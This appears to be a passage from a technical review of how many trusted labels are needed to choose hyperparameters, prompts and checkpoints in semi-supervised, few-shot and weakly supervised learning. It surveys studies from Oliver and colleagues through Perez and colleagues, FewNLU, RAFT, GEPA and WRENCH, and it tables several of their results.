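The question of how many labels a choice needs became pressing in semi-supervised learning, which trains on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. Here too, researchers usually hid most of a benchmark's training labels but kept its validation labels. *Mean teachers are better role models* (2017), which introduced one of the best-known methods, acknowledges that a real project would not have such a large labelled validation set and describes the practice as common in research.

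Many semi-supervised learning papers that used SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, trained on 1,000 labels and tuned on about 7,000. In *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* (2018), three years before Perez and colleagues, Oliver, Odena and colleagues pointed out that anyone who really had those 7,000 labels would train on them.

"Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms" reimplemented five semi-supervised methods on the same image network and ran 1,000 tuning trials for each method and for a baseline trained only on the labelled examples. Equal tuning shrank the benefit of unlabelled data. For one method, the Π-model, an earlier paper had reported that unlabelled data cut the error on CIFAR-10 from 34.9% to 12.4%. In the new comparison, the error fell from 20.3% to 16.4%. Much of the original improvement seems to have come from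 a weak baseline, though the two papers also used different networks.

These comparisons still relied on the usual large validation sets, so Oliver and colleagues also tested smaller ones. Using Hoeffding's inequality, they calculated that keeping the estimation error below one point would take nearly 20,000 labels, and the differences between methods were often about one point or less. They then took models trained on 1,000 SVHN labels with each method and scored them on random validation subsets of various sizes, ten subsets per size. They could tell some of the methods apart with 1,000 validation labels, as many as were used for training, but not with about 100.

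Because models can be easier to compare when scored on the same examples, they repeated the analysis using the difference between each method's error and the Π-model's on the same subset. These differences still varied more between subsets than the methods differed from one another. They concluded that using realistically small validation sets to choose models may not be feasible, and that methods which need heavy tuning may have limited practical use.

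The SVHN results make this plausible. Test errors for the five methods ran from 5.4% to 7.6%, a range of just over 2 points. An error rate of 6% has a standard error of 2.4 points with 100 labels and 0.75 points with 1,000. The best three methods were within 0.3 points of one another, so ranking them would have taken many thousands of labels. But a developer loses little by picking the wrong one of three methods that perform almost equally well. The experiment shows that small validation sets can't support a published ranking of good methods, but it is weaker evidence about whether they can keep a developer away from bad settings.

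Zhai, Oliver and colleagues (2019), in *S4L*, tested that a year later. (Avital Oliver was also first author of the 2018 study.) They object that the earlier study never checked whether a small validation set would find the best model, especially among different hyperparameter settings for a single method. They took the models they had trained while tuning an ordinary supervised baseline on 1% of ImageNet's labels, about 13,000 images, and scored each on 1,000 validation images (one per class), on 5,000, and on the full set of 50,046. Scores on each smaller set correlated at 0.99 with scores on the full set, and the best model on 1,000 images was also the best on all 50,046. Zhai and colleagues conclude that "a tiny validation set is enough" for selecting hyperparameters.

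The correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because the models' accuracies ranged from almost zero to nearly 50%. If true accuracies have a standard deviation of s and the scores have a random error of e, their correlation is about s/√(s² + e²). On 1,000 images, e is about 1.5 points, so the correlation is 0.99 when s is 12 points. If the candidates were all decent models and s were only one point, the same 1,000 labels would give a correlation of about 0.55. The same model scored highest on both sets, which is better evidence, but this is one result from one search that didn't include semi-supervised methods.

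So the two studies are consistent. A search over learning rates and training times usually includes many settings that fail badly, and a few hundred labels are enough to avoid those, but choosing among the last few good candidates can take thousands. "Tiny" is also relative, since a set of 1,000 labels is larger than many weak-supervision projects could obtain.

### What researchers did afterwards

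Some researchers use smaller validation sets. *Deep Semi-Supervised Learning for Time Series Classification* (2021) followed the 2018 guidelines and used 1,000 validation labels where comparable work had used 4,000 or more. *DMT* (2020) used only 200 validation images on CIFAR-10. Each image then changes accuracy by half a percentage point, so many hyperparameter settings would tie. To break ties, DMT scores each correct answer by the probability the model assigned to it instead of giving it a full point. This extracts more information from each label but also rewards models for being confident.

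Other studies relied less on labelled validation data for tuning. *Can semi-supervised learning reduce the amount of manual labelling* (2021), a study of radio galaxies, took most of its settings from the computer-vision literature and limited the validation set to 20% of the labelled data, with a minimum size. *Revisiting semi-supervised learning in the era of foundation models* (2025) used no validation labels to choose settings. It ranked the settings on seven measures computed from unlabelled data and took the one with the best average rank.

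Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Systematic comparison of semi-supervised and self-supervised learning for medical image classification*, found that a recent benchmark had still tuned on 23,640 labelled images of kidney cells while training on only 80 or 400. They compared methods on four medical datasets, using validation sets no larger than the training sets. For the kidney images, they used 400 labels for training and 400 for validation. All 16 methods improved on test data as the hyperparameter search went on, so validation sets of a few hundred labels were large enough to guide the search.

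They also compared tuning with copying hyperparameters that worked on another dataset and training on all the labels. This comparison is fair under a trusted-label budget because both approaches use the same labels. The copied settings came from either CIFAR-10 or the kidney images. Tuning beat both in 22 of the 33 combinations of method and target dataset, and when it lost, the gap was at most about seven points. Copied settings were riskier. On heart ultrasound images, one method fell from 93.7% to 58.3% with the settings from CIFAR-10, and on eye scans another failed to train at all. Copying takes much less computing, though, since it needs one training run instead of a search lasting 25 to 100 hours.

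A developer without validation labels also has no good way to choose between checkpoints. Huang and colleagues noticed that checkpoints one pass over the data apart could differ by more than five points in test accuracy, even with similarly low training losses.

Their smallest validation set held 235 labels, and selection with fewer labels can do harm. *The Sample Complexity of Parameter-Free Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2025) fine-tuned the last layer of CLIP on CIFAR-10 and chose the hyperparameters by validation loss. With 32 or fewer shots for validation, the chosen model was worse than CLIP without any fine-tuning. A more cautious rule, which also accounts for each candidate's distance from the original model, avoided this harm. With 64 or more shots, the two rules performed almost identically.

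A very small validation set can also lead a developer to miss an improvement. *LAMP* (2026), a method for adapting models like CLIP to new tasks, includes a simpler baseline among its candidates. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, tuning with 540 validation images per class beat the baseline by 5.3 or 6.7 points, depending on the model. With one validation image per class, the search selected the baseline in 19 of 20 cases.

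Developers can get somewhat more out of the labels they have by repeating the split into training and validation data several times and averaging the scores. Oliver and colleagues doubted that this would reduce the noise enough to justify the extra computing. In simulations with small label budgets, *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026) found that averaging over 20 splits was equivalent to using a test set 2.2 to 10.5 times larger. This requires training every candidate 20 times.

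Another way is to combine several top checkpoints instead of choosing one. *ε-Seg++* (2026), which outlines structures in electron-microscope images, compared the best checkpoint with a combination of the top five, drawing 50 validation sets of each size. In the worst draw, the combination did better in 72 of 84 pairings of training and validation budgets, including every pairing where the validation set was at most a quarter the size of the training set.

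## Choosing prompts and hyperparameters from the few training examples alone

A developer with only a handful of labelled examples can't spare any for a separate validation set, but can hide each training example in turn and check how well the model predicts it from the others. Perez and colleagues tested whether such checks are enough to choose a prompt or a hyperparameter. If they were, true few-shot learning would need no trusted labels beyond the training set. In their experiments, the choices made this way were hardly better than random ones.

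### Scoring a prompt with five examples

A large language model can learn a task from solved examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. The wording around the examples can change its accuracy a lot, so a developer wants to know which wording will work best on new questions. Let A be a learning algorithm, which here includes the wording, and split the labelled examples into K equal parts, called folds, F_1 to F_K. Cross-validation tests A on each fold after it has learned from all the others:

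CV(A) = (1/K) Σ_k L( A(all folds except F_k); F_k )

Minimum description length tests A on each fold after it has learned only from the folds that come before:

MDL(A) = (1/K) Σ_k L( A(F_1, …, F_{k−1}); F_k )

L is the loss, −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. The name "description length" comes from data compression. If a sender and a receiver both have the questions and the model, the sender needs only a short message to convey answers to which the model assigns high probability. The total loss measures the length of that message, and a prompt that shortens it presumably helps the model perform the task.

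With five examples and one example per fold, the model sees the following:

| Example to predict | Examples shown for cross-validation | Examples shown for description length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | none |
| 2 | 1, 3, 4, 5 | 1 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 4, 5 | 1, 2 |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3, 5 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |

The order of the examples also affects a language model's answers, so Perez and colleagues averaged both scores over all 120 possible orders. They used the loss instead of accuracy because accuracy on five examples can take only six values, and many prompts would tie.

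The loss has its own drawback, which is that a single example can decide which prompt scores better. In a made-up case, the model under prompt A gives the correct answers to the five examples probabilities of 0.6, 0.5, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.6, for an average loss of 0.55. Under prompt B, the probabilities are 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.05, for an average loss of 0.71. Cross-validation picks A, although B does much better on four of the five examples. If the developer had labeled a different fifth example, to which B gave a probability of 0.9, B's loss would have been 0.13 and cross-validation would have picked B.

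### Results on factual questions

The main prompt experiment used LAMA, a benchmark that tests language models on facts such as Dante's birthplace. It covers 41 relations, such as "born in". For each relation, Perez and colleagues collected up to 16 prompts, about 12 on average, from handwritten templates, automatic paraphrases and sentences in Wikipedia. They gave five solved examples to each of nine models, with 82 million to 175 billion parameters.

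On average, prompts chosen by either criterion were five to seven percentage points less accurate than the best prompt. They closed 20 to 40% of the gap between the average prompt and the best one. With the largest GPT-3 model, cross-validation found the best prompt 21% of the time, compared with 9% for a random pick. Smaller models with prompts chosen using held-out data often beat larger models with prompts chosen using only the five examples.

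Selection also lowers accuracy in many cases, even though it raises accuracy on average. For models of up to 6.7 billion parameters, Perez and colleagues found that cross-validation beat the average prompt only about 56% of the time, and description length about 55%. Across all the models, selection had about a 27% chance of lowering accuracy by about 13%. For the largest model, the chosen prompt was 40% worse than average about one time in twenty.

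Penalising prompts whose scores varied a lot between orderings did not really improve prompt selection, and neither did averaging over more than a fairly small number of orderings. Three other selection criteria chose prompts of about the same quality. On three classification tasks with only three or four prompts each, the chosen prompt was still usually several points worse than the best one.

Surprisingly, more examples didn't clearly help. Perez and colleagues tried up to 40, about as many as fitted into the models' prompts, but neither the accuracy of the chosen prompt nor the chance of finding the best one rose consistently. Forty labels should often be enough to tell two prompts apart when one is five points better. More examples may not have helped because both criteria rank prompts by loss, while the test measures accuracy. As with prompt B above, a single confident mistake can outweigh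 several correct answers in the loss.

### How much of the gap is luck?

The "best" prompt is the one with the highest accuracy on held-out questions. Perez and colleagues describe only one set of 120 test questions per relation, so they seem to have picked the best prompt and scored it on the same questions. If so, its score is too high, just as the highest of ten validation scores is. The score of a prompt chosen from the five training examples doesn't have this problem, so the gap between the two scores is too large by the full amount of the error. Averaging over 41 relations doesn't remove the error, because luck can raise the best prompt's score in every relation.

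A rough calculation gives the size of the error. If selection left a gap of about six points and closed about 30% of the total gap, the best prompt scored about 8.6 points above the average one. The highest of 12 scores from a normal distribution lies about 1.63 standard deviations above the mean on average, so the prompts' scores had a standard deviation of about 5.3 points. Some of this spread reflects real differences between prompts, and some is noise from using only 120 questions. Suppose all the prompts for a relation were tested on the same questions, and for any two prompts, one was right and the other wrong on 10% of the questions. The best score would then be about 1.3 points too high, or about 2.6 points too high if the figure were 20%.

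On these assumptions, the true gap between the chosen and best prompts is roughly 3.4 to 4.7 points instead of six, and selection closed 35 to 43% of the total instead of 30%. The noise also makes selection look worse at finding the best prompt, since the prompt with the top score on 120 questions isn't always the best one. Giving up held-out labels therefore does hurt prompt selection, but probably less than reported. The comparison with the average prompt is more reliable because it doesn't involve picking a prompt by its test score, although noise somewhat exaggerates the spread of gains and losses.

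### Settings for ADAPET

Perez and colleagues then tested hyperparameter selection using ADAPET, at the time the leading few-shot method on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks. ADAPET builds on PET, which turns each task into a fill-in-the-gap question and fine-tunes a model to fill the gap with the right label. In *Improving and Simplifying Pattern Exploiting Training*, Tam, Menon and colleagues (2021) reported that ADAPET outperformed PET and its stronger variant iPET with only 32 labelled examples per task. They also reported using the full development (validation) set to choose the checkpoint and the share of words to hide during training. For the BoolQ task, that set holds 3,270 questions.

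Perez and colleagues made both choices from the 32 examples. There were four possible checkpoints and four masking shares, so 16 settings. They split the 32 examples into eight folds for cross-validation, picked a setting, and retrained ADAPET on all 32 examples. They repeated this with four different training sets. The average scores over the eight tasks were:

| How the setting was chosen | Average score |
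|---|---|
| Worst of 16, according to the validation set | 69.4 |
| Cross-validation | 73.0 |
| Description length | 73.4 |
| At random (the mean of all 16) | 73.9 |
| Best of 16, according to the validation set | 77.2 |

Neither criterion beat a random choice, but neither was reliably worse, since their averages had standard deviations of two to three points across the four training sets. ADAPET dropped from first place to below both PET and iPET, which had published scores of 74.1 and 76.8. Perez and colleagues took this as evidence that validation examples can create a false appearance of progress.

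Here too, the best setting was chosen and scored on the same examples, which can inflate its score, especially when the validation set is small. Suppose all 16 settings were equally good and any two of the trained models differed on 10% of the questions. On COPA, which has 100 validation questions, the best setting would then beat the average by about four points through luck alone, and the actual gap was 3.7. On RTE, which has 277, luck would produce a gap of 2.4 points, and the actual gap was 5.9. On BoolQ, luck would produce a gap of 0.7 points, and the actual gap was 1.9. Luck could therefore explain the whole gap on the tasks with the smallest validation sets, but not on those with larger ones.

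Chance in training also affects the results. Two of the four masking shares were 10% and 10.5%, a difference that should hardly matter, but fine-tuning on 32 examples can give quite different models from one run to the next. A large validation set helps partly by letting a developer recognise and keep a run that happened to go well. Cross-validation can't do this, nor can any other method that chooses settings in advance, because the final model comes from a new run.

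In an appendix, Perez and colleagues estimated how many labels cross-validation would need to choose a better-than-average setting for ADAPET. On two tasks, it needed more than 2,000 to 3,000 examples. On BoolQ, even 9,000 examples weren't enough. These numbers are far higher than the sample-size formulas predict, and they suspect that retraining is the reason. They suggest that a single split into training and validation sets might work better with this much data, because the developer could keep the model that did well. The estimate comes from a preliminary analysis of one method with a narrow range of settings, so it doesn't show that choosing hyperparameters always takes thousands of labels.

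### Whether PET and iPET were untuned

ADAPET's fall in the ranking shows false progress only if the methods it fell below were not tuned in the same way. The sources disagree about whether they were. Tam and colleagues copied most of PET's hyperparameters and wrote that its developers had "presumably" used the full development set to choose them. But *It's Not Just Size That Matters* (2020), which reported the PET and iPET scores, states that no development set was used to optimise hyperparameters and that the settings came from the original PET paper.

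That original paper, *Exploiting Cloze Questions for Few Shot Text Classification and Natural Language Inference* (2020), compares learning rates and training lengths by test accuracy, using 100 labelled Yelp reviews. The paper's standard setting was best for ordinary supervised training, while PET did better with fewer steps. This is some evidence that those two hyperparameters were not tuned in PET's favour. PET also beat the supervised baseline at every setting tested.

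Labels from other tasks therefore probably influenced PET's settings, but there is no direct evidence that SuperGLUE's validation labels did. The comparison was also uneven in other ways. Perez and colleagues reran ADAPET under strict rules with a single prompt, but took the scores for PET and iPET from earlier papers. Those two methods also combined several prompts and used about 9,000 unlabelled examples per task, while ADAPET used no unlabelled examples.

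A fairer test would choose the settings for all three methods in the same way. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *FewNLU*, did this with a procedure they call Multi-Splits. They randomly divided the labelled examples in half, trained on one half and validated on the other, and repeated this with new random divisions. They then chose the setting with the best average validation score. Each run trained on 32 examples and validated on another 32, so the trusted-label budget was 64, twice that of Perez and colleagues. They tested the methods on ALBERT, the pretrained model that the earlier papers had used, and on DeBERTa, a stronger one.

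| Method | Published, validation set | Published, hidden test set | Zheng and colleagues, ALBERT | Zheng and colleagues, DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PET | 74.1 | 74.0 | 70.7 | 79.0 |
| iPET | 76.8 | 75.4 | 72.1 | 81.4 |
| ADAPET | 77.3 | 76.0 | 74.4 | 79.0 |

(The averages of Zheng and colleagues leave out one of the eight tasks, so their scores are comparable with one another but not with the published ones.)

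On ALBERT, ADAPET again beats both older methods, and its lead over PET is slightly larger than in the published results. So its advantage on the original model doesn't seem to have come from uncounted validation labels. But on DeBERTa, ADAPET only ties with PET and falls behind iPET. A developer who relied on the published ranking would have chosen well for ALBERT but not for DeBERTa, and the tuning labels don't explain that difference.

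Zheng and colleagues conclude that earlier papers generally overestimated performance on RTE and COPA. Their results clearly support this only for COPA, where all six methods they compare scored lower than published, with PET falling from 95.0 to 81.8. On RTE, three methods scored lower and three scored higher. On WiC, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, five of the six scored higher.

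### Why larger validation halves help

Multi-Splits gives up half the training data in each run for a larger validation set. To see whether this is worthwhile, Zheng and colleagues used it to choose settings for PET on DeBERTa and compared it with cross-validation and description length. They measured the test score of the chosen setting and the rank correlation between validation and test scores across all settings. The correlation is 1 if both scores put the settings in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

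| Procedure | Test score, 64 labels | Rank correlation, 64 labels | Test score, 32 labels | Rank correlation, 32 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Splits | 79.0 | 0.72 | 73.6 | 0.57 |
| Cross-validation | 78.7 | 0.44 | 74.6 | 0.31 |
| Description length | 77.0 | 0.37 | 69.8 | 0.24 |

Multi-Splits gave the most trustworthy ranking with both budgets. But with 32 labels, cross-validation led to a better final score, probably because it trains on 24 examples while Multi-Splits trains on only 16. This result doesn't fit Zheng and colleagues' claim that the number of labels doesn't change their conclusion. Description length came last of the three on every measure.

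They also tried leave-one-out cross-validation, which validates on a single example at a time, and it did very badly on the three tasks they tested. On BoolQ, its rank correlation was −0.80, so settings with better validation scores tended to have worse test scores. Perez and colleagues used leave-one-out for their prompt experiments, although they scored the held-out example by loss, which carries more information than whether the answer was right. Part of Perez and colleagues' negative result may therefore come from using leave-one-out. But Zheng and colleagues still got a useful ranking from 64 labels, so the estimate of several thousand doesn't carry over to PET.

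### Using all the prompts

Prompts were the most influential choice that Zheng and colleagues studied. On RTE, with every other setting fixed, PET's accuracy ranged from 61.1% to 80.3% across five prompts, so a developer who picks one at random takes a considerable risk.

Schick and Schütze replied to Perez and colleagues that the developer doesn't have to pick a single prompt. PET fine-tunes a separate model for each prompt, uses these models together to label a pool of unlabelled examples, and trains a final classifier on those labels. They tested this on news articles, Yelp reviews and questions from Yahoo, with 10 or 100 labelled examples per task and 23 prompts. The final classifier beat even the best single prompt on all three tasks. Accuracy barely changed when they added prompts and label names made of random words, even when more than half were meaningless. Four sensible prompts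 did almost as well as all 23.

This avoids having to choose a prompt, but it doesn't show that a few examples are enough to choose one. PET also needs unlabelled text and several training runs. The unlabelled text may be the easier of the two to provide. When Schick and Schütze had a language model write this text, accuracy was usually within one point of the result with real text.

A developer still has to set the learning rate and the length of training. Schick and Schütze found that the same two learning rates worked best on all three tasks, and that other settings mattered less. They also restarted a run with a different random seed if the model got less than half of its own training examples right or gave every input the same label. These checks need no extra labels and catch some of the failures that make a random choice of settings risky, but they can't find the best setting.

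### Benchmarks without a validation set

It is hard to use a benchmark that everyone can tune on to test whether these habits carry over to new tasks. *RAFT* (Alex, Lifland and colleagues, 2021) introduced a benchmark that gives researchers nothing to tune on except the training examples. Each task, such as finding reports of drug side effects or unfair clauses in terms of service, has 50 randomly chosen labelled examples. The developers chose that number because, in their experience, it is about as many as people are willing to label for a task with a few thousand unlabelled examples. Researchers submit predictions for the test examples, and the organisers score submissions only once a week so that researchers learn little from repeated attempts.

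The protection is imperfect because the test labels for nine of the 11 tasks are public elsewhere, though Alex and colleagues say they are not trivial to find. *FLEX* (2021), a benchmark that tests how well models transfer to new language tasks, also provides no extra validation data. It adds a method for choosing the number and size of its test tasks so that scores are precise without too much computing.

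On RAFT, PET had an average F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, of 69.6, compared with 62.7 for GPT-3 and 73.5 for non-expert humans. About six months after PET's result, *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning* (2022) reported 75.8 for T-Few, a method that trains only a small number of parameters. T-Few used the benchmark's standard prompts and was the first method to beat the human baseline.

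These results are the best evidence that strong few-shot performance doesn't depend on a hidden validation set. Perez and colleagues found that choosing settings from a few examples works poorly. The results are consistent with that finding because, on the new tasks, PET and T-Few mostly used settings that their developers had already found to work across many tasks.

Fixed settings can also allow a fair comparison with a method that is usually tuned. *Efficient Few-Shot Learning Without Prompts* (2022) included ADAPET as a baseline and assumed that no development data were available, so it turned off checkpoint selection and used the model from the end of training, after 1,000 batches. ADAPET therefore uses no labels to choose its stopping point, although it might do worse than with a well-chosen checkpoint.

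### Checkpoints for image models

Research on few-shot image recognition has gone through a similar change. Its methods usually adapt a vision-language model such as CLIP using a few labelled images per class. *Enabling Validation for Robust Few-Shot Recognition* (Wang, Liu and Kong, 2025) reports that many earlier methods tuned their hyperparameters on a held-out labelled set or even on the test set. Its ImageNet comparison marks every method as tuned on the test set except four, one of which is the paper's own.

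Training accuracy is a poor substitute for validation accuracy, because it keeps rising as the model overfits. Wang, Liu and Kong instead search a public collection of captioned images for pictures that match each class name. The results are only weakly labelled. A search for "lemon", for example, also brings up a yellow umbrella. A larger problem is that the retrieved pictures look different from the task's own images, so fine-tuning on the task steadily lowers accuracy on the retrieved pictures. A developer who validates on them in the usual way would always keep the original model.

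Their solution is to reward a checkpoint for what it has learned and for what it has kept. Let G be its gain in accuracy on the training images, measured from the lowest value that any checkpoint reached. Let P be the same quantity for the retrieved images. They choose the checkpoint with the highest value of

gF1 = 2GP / (G + P)

Typically, G is zero at the start of training and P is zero at the end, so the score selects a checkpoint in between. In the ImageNet experiment, it selected the checkpoint from the third pass over the data. According to the test labels, the best checkpoints came from the third to seventh passes.

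They also used the score to decide how many layers of CLIP to fine-tune, and settled on the top four. That version got 73.4% of the ordinary test images right and averaged 61.8% on four harder test sets, where the images differ in style or content from the training data. Fine-tuning every layer gave 72.3% and 59.3%. Choosing with the test labels would have gained less than 0.1 points on the ordinary images and nothing on average on the harder ones. This is a much better result than Perez and colleagues got from the training examples alone, and the extra information came from weak labels.

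The experiment used 16,000 trusted labels, 16 for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so it was few-shot only per class. Wang, Liu and Kong also used test accuracy to compare gF1 with other scores, so the test labels may have influenced the design of a rule that doesn't need them. The rule is simple, though, and they report that their full method also beat earlier ones on four other benchmarks.

### Prompt optimisers

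Developers now often leave the writing of prompts to a program, which can try far more versions than a person would. A prominent example is GEPA, which Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, introduced for systems built from one or more language-model calls. It goes through the following loop:

1. Pick an existing prompt and run the system with it on three training examples.
2. Show a language model the attempts, the scores and any written feedback, and ask it for a better prompt.
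3. Run the new prompt on the same three examples, and discard it if the score hasn't improved.
4. Otherwise, score it on the whole validation set and add it to the pool.

GEPA picks the next prompt to revise from those that scored best on at least one validation example. When the budget runs out, it returns the prompt with the highest average validation score.

The budget is measured in rollouts, each of which runs the system on one example and scores the result. Agrawal and colleagues report that GEPA beat GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, by an average of six points over six benchmarks while using up to 35 times fewer rollouts. Their budget includes validation rollouts, which they acknowledge make up most of it. They also count training rollouts separately, and by that count GEPA needed as few as six to match GRPO's best validation score on one task.

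None of these figures is a count of labels, but one can be worked out from the split sizes in an appendix. Three of the benchmarks have 150 training and 300 validation examples each, so GEPA had access to 450 trusted examples, two thirds of them for selection. A privacy task has 111 of each, and a set of competition mathematics problems has 45 of each. Perez and colleagues would call this tuned few-shot learning. "Six training rollouts" measures how quickly GEPA learns from examples, not how few labels it needs.

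In Agrawal and colleagues' method, validation scores decide which prompts the language model rewrites, so they influence which new prompts are created. Agrawal and colleagues write that these scores serve only to select candidates and don't produce a learning signal. That is true of the feedback, since the model rewriting the prompts never receives the validation examples.

GEPA keeps its advantage over the methods in the comparison when the validation examples are counted, because GRPO used the same validation sets for early stopping and the competing prompt optimisers had the same splits. On the open model Qwen3 8B, GEPA averaged 54.9 against 48.9 for GRPO. On GPT-4.1 Mini, it averaged 65.2 against 58.7 for the widely used prompt optimiser MIPROv2. The experiments don't show how much of the gain would remain with a smaller validation set, which Agrawal and colleagues suggest as future work,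 mainly to save rollouts.

The total number of labels may also be too coarse a measure for comparing such programs. *Beneath the Surface* (2026), a study of methods that let AI agents improve themselves, points out that GEPA and another method, A-Evolve, apply their tests for improvement at different stages and to different tasks. GEPA tests prompts on training examples before any validation, so it filters out some weak prompts without using the validation set. Two programs with the same 450 labels could therefore test very different numbers of candidates on the validation set, and so differ in their risk of choosing one that scored well by chance.

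## Training on the validation labels instead of selecting with them

The fair comparison that Perez and colleagues proposed can test any method meant to save labels. The developer trains a gold-only baseline on the trusted labels that the method used for selection, then scores both models on the same test set. A weakly supervised method also learns from weak labels, so if it loses to the baseline, the developer would have done better to train on the validation set and ignore the weak labels.

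The answer can change with the number of labels. A model learns little from five examples per class, though they may be enough to rule out a bad checkpoint, while fifty per class can be enough to train a decent classifier. So it helps to repeat the test at several budgets and look for the point where the gold-only baseline catches up.

### Finding objects in photographs

*Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (Choe, Oh and colleagues, 2020) ran the test on models that mark where an object is in a photograph. The weak training labels name the object but don't show its position, so they are incomplete rather than wrong.

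The standard method, class activation mapping (CAM), dates from 2016. It starts from an ordinary image classifier that scores every patch of the image for every class and then averages. For N patches X_1 to X_N, the score for class c is

h_c = (1/N) Σ_i f_c(X_i)

Training compares only the average of the patch scores f_c(X_i) with the label. CAM uses the individual scores and marks the patches above some threshold as the object. It often marks just the most distinctive part, such as a duck's head, so later methods train the classifier to use more of the object, for instance by hiding parts of the image. Published scores rose from 49.4% to 62.3% on CUB, a collection of bird photographs, and from 43.6% to 48.7% on ImageNet.

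Choe and colleagues argue that class labels alone can't determine where an object is. Duck photographs show more water than duck's feet, so water may be the better clue that a photograph contains a duck. A classifier that estimates these probabilities perfectly would then score water above feet, and no threshold could include the feet and leave out the water. Information about location must therefore come from another source, and earlier papers had introduced it when choosing hyperparameters. Several compared settings on the test set, and one chose its threshold after "observing a few qualitative results".

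To even things out, Choe and colleagues gave every method the same validation images with full location labels: 10 per class for ImageNet, about 5 for CUB and 25 for a third dataset, OpenImages. That makes 10,000, 1,000 and 2,500 images. For each method they drew 30 random hyperparameter settings, trained a model with each, and kept the one that did best on these images. They repeated this for three network architectures. They also scored each model at its own best threshold, so that no method could gain just by suiting a conventional one. (The best threshold comes from the test images, which is a small use of test labels, but every method gets it.)

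CAM averaged 63.8% over the three datasets, and the five newer methods ranged from 1.1 points below that to 0.2 points above. Almost all the published improvement had disappeared, but unequal validation was only one reason. Earlier papers had also used different training schedules, and many had fixed the threshold at a value that favoured methods with more spread-out scores.

The gold-only baseline was a network trained on the validation images themselves. It scored 66.3% on ImageNet, against 63.5% for CAM, and its lead was much larger on the other two datasets. But this first version used all the validation images for training, which left none for choosing the baseline's settings, and Choe and colleagues later called that unrealistic. In the longer *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2020), they chose the baseline's learning rate and output resolution using 20% of the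 validation images, then trained the final model on all of them. The labels used for tuning therefore came from the same budget as those used for training. They also changed the scoring, so the results of the two versions aren't directly comparable.

| Model | ImageNet | CUB | OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAM, first version | 63.5 | 68.8 | 59.1 |
| Trained on the validation images, first version | 66.3 | 92.0 | 68.7 |
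| CAM, longer version | 62.4 | 70.8 | 60.5 |
| Trained on the validation images, longer version | 65.6 | 85.0 | 66.4 |

The result held after the correction, and none of the five newer methods now beat CAM on average. The crossover on ImageNet came at 3 images per class, compared with 8 to 10 in the first version. On CUB and OpenImages, one image per class was enough. CUB is an easy case for direct training because every photograph shows a bird, so one image for each of the 200 species gives 200 similar examples.

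The weakly supervised methods had 1.2 million class labels on ImageNet and still did worse than a model trained on 10,000 images with bounding boxes. That is less surprising if class labels lack the information the task needs. Rules that label text are different because their outputs are guesses at the correct answer.

### Rule-labelled text

Zhu and colleagues took eight of the WRENCH datasets. Four are text classification (AGNews, IMDb, Yelp and TREC), two ask for the relation between a pair of words or chemicals (SemEval and ChemProt), and two ask a model to mark names in sentences (CoNLL-03 and OntoNotes). They compared five ways of learning from the weak labels, all starting from the same pretrained language model, RoBERTa-base:

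- plain fine-tuning on the weak labels;
- the reweighting method of Ren and colleagues;
- MLC, which uses trusted labels to learn how to correct the weak ones;
- BOND and COSINE, which retrain a model on its own predictions.

Fine-tuning RoBERTa directly on the validation sets beat all five in almost every case. But those sets hold between 178 and 12,000 labels, so a defender of weak supervision could object that a real project would have far fewer, or none.

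Zhu and colleagues therefore tried doing without. They selected models in three ways: with trusted validation labels, with validation labels from the same rules that had labelled the training data, and with no validation at all, using five randomly drawn settings. They measured the relative gain over the rules themselves,

G = (P_method − P_rules) / P_rules

where P is the score on the test set. A trained model with G at or below zero is pointless, because a developer could just run the rules on new text. With trusted validation labels, every method had a clear gain. With weak validation labels the gains nearly vanished, and the selected models were no better than those with random settings. (The reweighting method and MLC are missing only from the third condition, since they can't run without a validation set.)

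The random settings were all moderate. For plain fine-tuning, the search covered only three similar learning rates and three warm-up lengths, so missing the right stopping point probably hurt performance more than picking a bad learning rate. Another experiment supports this. Early in training on weak labels, RoBERTa predicted the correct labels better than the weak ones, but its predictions later shifted toward the weak labels. Two similar models with much less pretraining fitted the weak labels more readily, and the one with the least pretraining fitted them better than the correct labels throughout training.

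Selection didn't need many trusted labels. As Zhu and colleagues increased the validation set from 5 to 50 examples per class, the benefit usually levelled off at around 30 per class, or around 200 sentences for the name-marking tasks, but most methods kept improving on IMDb. This fits the earlier calculation that a few hundred labels are enough to avoid bad candidates.

But even 30 labels per class are enough to train on. Zhu and colleagues gave the same number of trusted labels to COSINE for validation and to RoBERTa for direct training. Below five per class, COSINE won. After that, direct training caught up quickly:

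| Dataset | Trusted labels at which direct training led COSINE |
|---|---|
| Three of the four text classification tasks | 10 per class |
| AGNews | 20 per class, with one of the fine-tuning methods |
| SemEval and ChemProt | often 10 to 20 per class |
| CoNLL-03 | 50 sentences |
| OntoNotes | 400 sentences |

Even 400 sentences are only about 0.3% of the weakly labelled sentences that COSINE trained on.

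The baseline used no extra validation labels to choose hyperparameters or decide when to stop training. Zhu and colleagues drew one set of hyperparameters at random from the ranges in the original papers and used it on all eight datasets. They trained for 6,000 steps without early stopping and reported the model from the last step. The training loss usually converged within 300 steps, so most models trained for at least twenty times as long as they needed, but this did no harm.

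One weakness of the comparison is that the best kind of fine-tuning varied between datasets. The four kinds tested were updating all the weights, updating only the bias terms, and adding small trainable parts in two different ways (adapters and LoRA). On AGNews with 20 labels per class, COSINE beat LoRA by about one percentage point but lost to adapters. A developer wouldn't know in advance which kind to use, and picking the best from the test results is itself selection on test labels. On most of the datasets, the point at which training on the validation labels overtakes selecting with them doesn't depend on this choice, but on AGNews it does.

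### Using the labels twice

The developer can use the same trusted labels for both selection and training. In continuous fine-tuning, the model first trains on the weak labels, with the trusted labels as its validation set, and then trains for another 6,000 steps on the trusted labels. Each trusted label still counts once towards the budget.

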